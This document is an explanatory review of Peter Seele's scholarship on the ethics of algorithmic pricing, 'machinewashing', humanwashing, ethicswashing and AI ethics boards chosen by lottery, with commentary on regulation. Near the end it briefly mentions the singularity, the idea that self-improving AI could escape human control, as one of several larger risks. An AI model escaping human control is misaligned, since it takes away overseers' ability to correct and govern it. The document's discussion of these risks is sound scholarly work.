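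They searched four databases for articles in English and did not restrict the search to leading journals, partly because much of the technical work appears in conference proceedings. They ended up with 315 articles from 1980 to 2019. Of these, 184 were about dynamic pricing, which adjusts a price over time as market conditions change, and 80 were about personalized pricing, which charges each customer according to what they are thought to be willing to pay. The other 51 were about pricing algorithms in general. The four scholars grouped the articles by theme and settled the themes in discussion. This approach suits such mixed material but relies heavily on their judgement.

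Dynamic pricing became common in the 1980s after American Airlines used it successfully. The simplest algorithm is a rule, such as raising the price of a Coke when the temperature passes 20 °C. More advanced ones learn from sales and adjust without a programmer's help. By the time of the review, more than 500 sellers on Amazon's marketplace were using algorithmic pricing. Personalized pricing requires more data, such as a customer's location, browsing history and past purchases.

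The review defines algorithmic pricing as a mechanism by which firms use data analytics to automatically generate "dynamic and customer-specific prices in real-time". According to the definition, the practice can involve price discrimination, in both the technical and the moral sense, so consumers and the public may see it as unethical, which can hurt the firm.

Read literally, the first part is too narrow. Most of the articles in the review are about cases like an airline raising a fare for everyone as seats sell out, where the price is dynamic but not customer-specific. The second part defines the practice partly by how the public might react, and it makes the ethical problem look like a risk to the company's reputation. This is close to the business-case reasoning that in 2018 Seele wanted to keep out of business ethics.

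The four scholars then sorted the effects by whether they concern individuals (the micro level), firms and their markets (meso), or society as a whole (macro). At each level they looked for effects that most ethical theories would approve of, effects that most would reject, and effects on which the theories disagree.

| Level | Good | Bad | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | Gains for consumers | Charging each person the most they will pay | Fairness and surge pricing |
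| Meso | Higher profits and efficiency | Costs of switching and operation | Competition and price wars |
| Macro | Smaller environmental footprint | Discrimination against groups | Effects on employment |

Algorithmic pricing has some considerable benefits. A Spanish retailer that used an algorithm to mark down food near its expiry date cut food waste by a third and raised revenue by 6.3 per cent. Charging more for electricity at peak times leads households to use less of it then, which reduces the need for extra power stations. The harms include prices that unintentionally disadvantage minorities, because a learning algorithm can pick up patterns that correlate with ethnicity, gender or disability.

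Most of the social benefits in the table come from dynamic pricing and most of the clear harms from personalization, although the table groups them as one practice. A supermarket can mark down yoghurt without knowing who is buying it, so a regulator could restrict personalized pricing and keep most of the environmental gains. The entry on switching costs is also out of place, because a firm that wastes money on software has made a bad investment, not a moral mistake.

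The review's judgments for each ethical school are deliberately tentative. Utilitarians, who judge by overall welfare, and contractarians, who ask what people would agree to, might welcome the greater efficiency and choice. Deontologists, who judge by duties and rights, would ask how the gains are distributed and whether economic freedom is more than consumer choice. Virtue ethicists would ask how the practice affects people's character and whether it helps them flourish. On privacy, contractarians and libertarians should object to the intrusion, and deontologists might join them, while utilitarians and virtue ethicists might look mainly at the practical consequences.

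The schools disagree about Uber's surge prices during terrorist attacks. A libertarian can say that passengers were free to refuse the fare. The review argues that a choice between an exorbitant price and no ride may be voluntary without being free in the everyday sense. It uses Dierksmeier's distinction between quantitative freedom, which means having more options, and qualitative freedom, which concerns how good and fair the options are.

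### Who gains from personalized prices

Suppose a seller has two identical items that cost nothing to make, and two buyers, one willing to pay 8 francs and the other 12. At a single price of 12 she sells one item and earns 12, and at 8 she sells both and earns 16, so 8 is the best single price. The second buyer then pays 4 francs less than the item is worth to him. If an algorithm can tell the buyers apart, the seller charges one 8 and the other 12 and earns 20, which economists call first-degree price discrimination. Both buyers still get the item but neither gains from the purchase, and the only effect here is to move 4 francs from the second buyer to the seller.

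The case for price discrimination becomes clear if the first buyer will pay at most 5 francs. The best single price is now 12, because selling to both at 5 would bring in only 10, but at 12 the first buyer doesn't buy. With personalized prices, the seller can charge the first buyer 4 and the second 12, earning 16 instead of 12. The first buyer gains 1 franc and the second is no worse off. Student discounts work this way. The review cites the philosopher Juan Elegido for the view that price discrimination need not be unfair. It also mentions an Indian delivery service that charges up to 50 per cent more in wealthy neighbourhoods, apparently without much protest.

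Much therefore depends on whether willingness to pay rises with wealth. It often does, but a poor customer with no car and only one shop nearby may be willing to pay more than a rich one who can shop elsewhere. If sellers compete for the customers most likely to leave, personalization can push prices down, and loyal customers may pay for the others' discounts. The review also reports research on cash-back sites, where every customer pays more in some conditions than they would under a uniform price.

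Fairness is harder to assess, because much of the research measures whether customers feel fairly treated. Customers object when they learn that others paid less, but less so when a firm presents the difference as an exclusive offer or makes prices difficult to compare. A company could therefore do better on this measure by hiding price differences. The review covers the risk that such framing misleads people but does not settle how to judge it.

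### Disclosure and the law

The review's practical proposals include audits of algorithms, certificates for algorithms and their developers, ethics boards, and "algorithmic reporting" modelled on CSR reporting. Seele and his three co-authors doubt that publishing the code would help, since consumers could not interpret it and even developers may not understand how a learning algorithm reached a price. Audits are the most promising of these ideas, because an auditor can test what prices different customers get. Algorithmic reporting would share the weaknesses of CSR reports and could become a form of machinewashing.

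Egan (2021), in *Mapping the Ethicality of Algorithmic Pricing*, summarized the review for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute and drew more specific policy conclusions. Egan argues that lawmakers should look into limiting how long firms may store customer data and should give consumers a right to have their profiles erased. Egan's claim that merchants need no explicit consent to use tracking cookies for pricing is too general, because European law requires it. However, consent has not always protected people. According to the review, after the Netherlands introduced a rule in 2012 on informing users about tracking, most websites refused entry to anyone who did not accept being tracked.

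Lawmakers have since mostly chosen to require disclosure. Since May 2022, European Union law has required online sellers to tell consumers when automated decision-making has personalized a price. The rule does not cover dynamic prices that are the same for everyone. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires many businesses to state beside a personalized price that an algorithm set it using the customer's personal data. The US Federal Trade Commission reported in January 2025 that firms selling pricing tools could use data as detailed as a person's location, browsing history and mouse movements.

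Competition law deals with a different danger, that algorithms help sellers keep prices high together. The review discusses a 2015 American case in which poster sellers on Amazon used shared pricing algorithms to fix prices. Since January 2026, California has expressly banned using a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. Such laws are harder to apply when learning algorithms arrive at high prices without any agreement.

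Disclosure also gives buyers only part of the information they need. The buyer who pays 12 francs learns from the notice that an algorithm used his data, but not that someone else paid 8.

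## The critique of corporate AI ethics

The public has to take most of what companies publish about the ethics of their AI on trust, just as a shopper has to trust a company about how its pricing algorithm works. When Seele and Schultz wrote about these claims in 2022, there were already good reasons to doubt them. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in 2019, business leaders praised "human-centered AI" in public but, according to the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose, told colleagues in private that they were racing to automate their own workforces. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, said in 2020 that the company had fired her after she criticized its approach to minority hiring and the biases in AI systems.

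### The analogy with greenwashing

In *From Greenwashing to Machinewashing*, Seele and Schultz (2022) credit a 2018 essay by Wagner with coining the term "machinewashing". This is doubtful, since the essay's title uses "ethics-washing" and the passage they quote is about ethics as a substitute for regulation. The word does appear in a 2019 Boston Globe article by Obradovich and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, who wrote that some public relations campaigns were creating "the surface illusion of positive change without the verifiable reality".

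The biologist Jay Westerveld coined the older word "greenwashing" in 1986 to describe hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels to save water but did not mention that this also cut the laundry bill.

Reasoning by analogy uses knowledge about a familiar field to draw conclusions about a less familiar one. It compares relations rather than surface features. A hotel and an AI company look very different, but both know more than their audience, gain from a good image and may have motives they don't mention. If these relations match, findings about hotels become hypotheses about AI companies, which researchers still have to test. To find where the analogy fails, Seele and Schultz list the assumptions behind research on greenwashing, such as that greenwashing is deliberate and that it benefits firms at society's expense, and ask whether each applies to AI.

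They define machinewashing as "a strategy that organizations adopt to engage in misleading behavior" about ethical AI or algorithmic systems. Companies can mislead through words, images, omissions or the algorithm itself, and may use machinewashing to lobby covertly and prevent stricter regulation. Because the word "strategy" implies intent, the definition raises the problem of proving intentions, which Seele's accusation-based definition of greenwashing had avoided.

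### The model and its examples

The model has five parts. The antecedents are the conditions that encourage machinewashing, mainly uncertainty about regulation, but also pressure from activists, the media, customers, investors and competitors. The goals include reputation, competitive advantage and legitimacy, and technology companies also want to keep control of their data, their algorithms and the debate about AI ethics. The practices are the ways companies mislead, and the manifestations are the forms these practices take, such as lists of principles. The outcomes include a better image, delayed legislation and trouble with staff. Google, for example, dropped an AI ethics council in 2019 after employees protested.

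In this model, pressure from activists can expose machinewashing, but it also gives companies a reason to start, since a company that nobody criticizes has little need to pretend. More scrutiny could therefore produce more machinewashing at first.

Seele and Schultz take five ways of misleading from research on greenwashing and add a sixth, in which the AI itself misleads. The table shows some of their examples.

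| Way of misleading | Greenwashing | Machinewashing |
|---|---|---|
| Words | "Eco-friendly" products | "Trustworthy AI" |
| Visuals | Flowers blooming from exhaust pipes | The humanlike show robot Sophia |
| Omission | Presenting a clean-up that the law required as voluntary | Rarely mentioning the many people who label training data |
| Symbolic action | Efficient light bulbs from a factory that pollutes rivers | An ethics committee that depends on management for money and approval |
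| Lobbying, open or covert | Advertising green credentials while lawmakers consider new rules | Funding a university institute for AI ethics |
| The AI itself | None | A software update that quietly changes what a system does |

Some of their other examples do not fit the definition, which concerns *ethical* AI. IBM's slogan that its Watson system was "helping doctors outthink cancer" was a claim about what the product could do. Deepfakes, which they list under the sixth heading, often come from people who make no claims about ethics. As an example of exaggeration, they quote the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who wrote in 2016 that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second, "either now or in the near future". AI has since taken over so much mental work that this looks more like a reasonable forecast. Later progress can make a claim about capability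 true in this way, but not a false claim about a company's past conduct.

The definition also presents lobbying as going beyond greenwashing, although Seele and Schultz list it as a greenwashing practice too. They treat only the lobbying of academics as specific to AI, but tobacco companies were funding favourable research decades earlier. Misleading people through the product itself is more plausibly new.

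### Where the analogy breaks down

Seele and Schultz name seven features of AI that limit the comparison. AI spread within a few years, and it has far more uses than most products. Few NGOs or public agencies monitor it. Its harms are hard to see, so a data leak attracts less attention than an oil spill. Even experts often cannot tell how a system works, and companies can use intellectual property law to keep the code secret. Updates change systems after their release. Automated decisions also make it unclear who is responsible. After a Tesla crashed in semi-automated mode, for example, people tended to blame the driver rather than the system.

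Several of these features are differences of degree. Carbon dioxide is invisible too, and a brand's supply chain can be almost as opaque as an algorithm. Updates are probably the most important difference in practice. An inspector who tests the water downstream of a dye works is checking a factory that will be much the same next week, but a software company can replace its model the day after an audit, so AI audits need repeating. Seele and Schultz think companies are unlikely to publish their code. They consider it more feasible for independent auditors to assess algorithms, or for a state body to do so in the way aviation authorities certify aircraft.

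The article proposes a model of machinewashing but does not measure how common it is. Its examples illustrate the model's categories and are not a sample of what companies do. Seele and Schultz recommend developing a questionnaire on how people perceive machinewashing, similar to the one Lock and Seele had developed on the credibility of reports. They also ask how companies' spending on lobbying against AI rules relates to their spending on AI ethics. Lobbying spending is partly public in the United States, where companies must disclose it, but few companies publish what they spend on AI ethics.

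### Humanwashing

A video of dancing robots made by the American company Boston Dynamics led Seele to use another term, "humanwashing". According to the newsletter *25.10 HUMANWASHING*, he argued in a 2021 Medium post that the company was deliberately projecting human qualities onto its machines, which he found striking in a firm with ties to the defence industry.

Seele, Schultz and Scorici (2022) defined humanwashing as the use of AI-enabled machines to mislead people about what the machines can do. A human face and prepared conversation can make a robot like Sophia seem more intelligent than it is, while dancing can make a robot seem more harmless than it is. The three researchers point out that Boston Dynamics developed its early robots with American military funding, and that in 2021 a competitor's nearly identical robot dog appeared with a gun mounted on it.

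The co-authors' definition includes unintentional deception, which makes it easier to apply than the one for machinewashing. But the evidence against Boston Dynamics is rather weak. The gun was on another company's robot, and Boston Dynamics labels videos of robots that it built with government money, as the co-authors acknowledge. The dance also showed what the robots could physically do. To find out whether such videos mislead anyone, researchers could show them to some people and not to others, then ask both groups what the robots can do. The co-authors leave such experiments to future research.

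### Lessons from business ethics

In another article from this period, Schultz and Seele argued that AI ethics could learn from decades of attempts to establish ethics inside companies. They proposed remedies in five areas: managing relations with stakeholders, reporting, regulation, education, and research on greenwashing.

Public bodies and companies issued more than 200 sets of voluntary AI guidelines within about five years. A review of 84 of them found broad agreement on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but less agreement on what these principles mean or how to apply them. Schultz and Seele compare the guidelines with earlier self-regulation in business, which one critic faulted for letting potential wrongdoers design the safeguards against them.

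Schultz and Seele's main historical example is Enron, the American energy company whose accounting fraud came to light in 2001. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act followed in 2002 and pushed listed companies to adopt codes of ethics for their senior staff. Accreditation bodies then began to expect business schools to teach ethics. Schultz and Seele propose something similar for computer science, because a review of 115 technology ethics courses had found little consistency in what they taught. They suggest, among other things, that students should not get a degree in AI without studying ethics.

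A code of ethics or a compulsory course can exist without affecting anyone's decisions. Enron had a long code of ethics when it collapsed. Schultz and Seele admit that business ethics has not made business ethical, and they do not expect AI ethics to do better. They also note that small firms can now copy and distribute AI at almost no cost, often out of public view, whereas NGOs gained their experience monitoring large, visible corporations.

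### Ethicswashing and ethics bashing

In *Digital ethicswashing*, Schultz, Conti and Seele (2024) use the term "ethicswashing" for communication that creates an impression of ethical AI when no substantive ethical theory, argument or application is in place, or no ethicists are involved. This term puts more weight on the misuse of ethics itself. The involvement of ethicists is a weak test, though, because a company can hire a philosopher and ignore the advice. Seele and Schultz had already listed in-house philosophers among the symbolic actions that people associate with machinewashing.

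The review uses content analysis to sort work from several disciplines into five themes: ethicswashing, ethics bashing, policymaking and regulation, watchdogs, and academia. It traces the rise of the issue to 2019, when the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European Union's expert group on AI, attacked the group's guidelines as ethicswashing. He wrote that industry organizes ethical debates "to buy time" and delay effective regulation.

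Schultz and colleagues then divide the subject into process, perception and outcome. Separating process from perception is useful because the two can differ, as in Seele's earlier categories of "potential" and "false" greenwashing.

The second theme is a side effect of the criticism. Bietti (2020) argues in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* that people who condemn ethicswashing can end up trivializing ethics and moral philosophy themselves. If critics treat every ethics board as public relations, companies have less reason to set up a good one. Seele has an obvious stake in this, since he teaches ethics, which companies misuse.

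### Choosing ethics boards by lottery

Seele developed his most concrete proposal for AI ethics boards with Ludovico Giacomo Conti, who teaches business ethics with him at USI. In *The contested role of AI ethics boards in smart societies* (2023), they argued that earlier proposals relied on experts and top-down control and neglected the systemic character of the problem. They proposed choosing board members by "qualified informed lotteries" instead.

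This two-step model combines sortition, the ancient practice of filling posts by lot, with the deliberation of a citizens' assembly, in which participants learn about an issue and discuss it before making recommendations. The lottery limits the company's control over who sits on the board, and the deliberation gives stakeholders a say. Conti and Seele expect the public to see the board and its decisions as more legitimate, and companies to have less influence over the board and less opportunity to use it for their own purposes.

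Suppose 100 people are eligible for a board of ten and 20 of them favour the company. If the company picks the members, it can fill every seat with its supporters. A random draw gives it two seats on average, and a majority of six or more in only about 0.4 per cent of cases. However, this protection depends on who is eligible. If the company sets the entry conditions and 60 of the 100 favour it, the draw gives it six seats on average.

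A common objection to sortition is that the people chosen may not know enough. Requiring qualifications would help, but it would shrink the pool and bring back some of the rule by experts that Conti and Seele criticize. How much members need to know depends on the question. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* describes a citizen jury in Brussels that considered a hypothetical AI system for distributing electricity during a shortage. Residents can judge whether a hospital should come before a shopping centre without understanding the software, but they would need an expert to tell them whether the software follows their decision. DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, holds that people chosen by lot can and should shape the development of AI.

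A more serious difficulty is that a lottery changes who is on a board but not what the board can do. *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* mentions that Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, whereas a Microsoft committee only advises the company's leadership. A company could ignore an advisory board chosen by lot as easily as one it appointed, and the lottery would make the board look more legitimate.

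### Telling serious ethics offices from symbolic ones

In *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) judge whether an ethics office is merely symbolic by whether it has power. They define ethicswashing as signalling a commitment to ethics without acting in line with it, so identifying it does not require proof of what the company intended. An office has power if it meets three conditions from a 1971 theory of organizations: it helps the organization cope with uncertainty, it is hard to replace, and it is central enough to the organization's work that closing it would soon cause serious disruption.

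Google's 2019 AI ethics council would have failed this test. Its members were unpaid outsiders who were to meet four times a year and give advice that developers could ignore. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it.

Biddle and colleagues suggest questions that journalists, auditors or regulators could ask. Some are about whether the office is genuine, for instance whether it gives developers specific requirements. Others are about its power, such as whether it can refuse to approve a project and has ever done so. The rest are about its budget and staff, and whether employees may criticize the company openly. If a company advertises its ethics but will not answer, that is a reason to suspect ethicswashing, though not proof.

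This improves on the machinewashing model, which has one broad category for symbolic action and no procedure for deciding whether a particular board belongs in it. Biddle and colleagues also show that a powerful office is not enough, because it may have too few staff for a large company, skip its reviews when a deadline is close, or use its power to cover up misconduct.

Their condition of centrality is questionable, however. An office that blocks dangerous products slows a company down, so closing it might speed up work. The office would then fail the test even though it had been effective. Biddle and colleagues partly answer this objection by arguing that closing the office would hurt the company if regulators, customers or indispensable employees insisted on ethical conduct. On this view, an ethics office gets much of its power from outside pressure. A board chosen by lot would need such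 pressure even more, because its members' distance from the developers makes them independent but also easier to do without. A legal right to veto projects would solve this, but few companies would grant one voluntarily.

### Harcourt's reservation

In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (2026), Edward Harcourt, the interim director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, thinks disdain for ethicswashing is justified but warns against "us-washing", in which people blame AI to feel better about themselves. He recalls a note on a station cash register that told staff to smile when giving change. He argues that people who had already turned smiles into a tool of customer service should not be surprised that they went on to build chatbots that commiserate with the bereaved.

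Seele criticizes companies rather than machines, so this only partly applies to his work. But Harcourt also rejects the idea that producers are greedy and consumers innocent, and in the machinewashing model the public is mainly an audience that companies deceive. People who enjoy a friendly robot video may not want to know what else the robot can do. Their complicity does not excuse a false statement by the company, which usually knows more than they do. Harcourt's example is also close to the theme of Seele's 2020 book, in which people become more like machines.

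### Regulation since 2022 and larger risks

Seele and Schultz based much of their argument on a lack of regulation and watchdogs. Their point about regulation is weaker now, because the European Union's AI Act bans systems that pose an unacceptable risk and requires developers to assess high-risk systems before selling them. However, an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported in July 2026 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force"). Biddle and colleagues still saw relatively little public policy on AI outside the EU in 2025.

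Oversight has also grown. Unver observes in *From Technocracy to Democracy* that ethics boards, impact assessments and audits increasingly shape how organizations comply with rules and manage risk. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind added to the scrutiny with an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. As rules take effect, companies will have less reason to use ethics to prevent regulation and more reason to look compliant, which audits that check only paperwork would help them do.

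Seele's publications also discuss larger dangers. In their article on lessons from business ethics, he and Schultz list the singularity (the idea that self-improving AI could escape human control), job loss and dehumanization as issues that often remain blurry. They recommend anticipating a major AI scandal "with fatal implications" rather than waiting for one. The Ethics and Communication Law Center's *Publications* page describes his 2021 essay on "The Machine Stops" as a philosophical speculation on the disintegration of technologically advanced societies. It also lists a 2022 article with Schultz and Knebel that treats cyberattacks as a "state of exception" and shifts the aim of cybersecurity from preventing attacks to surviving them. The phrase recalls his 2009 essay on late antiquity, when the exceptional state had become normal.
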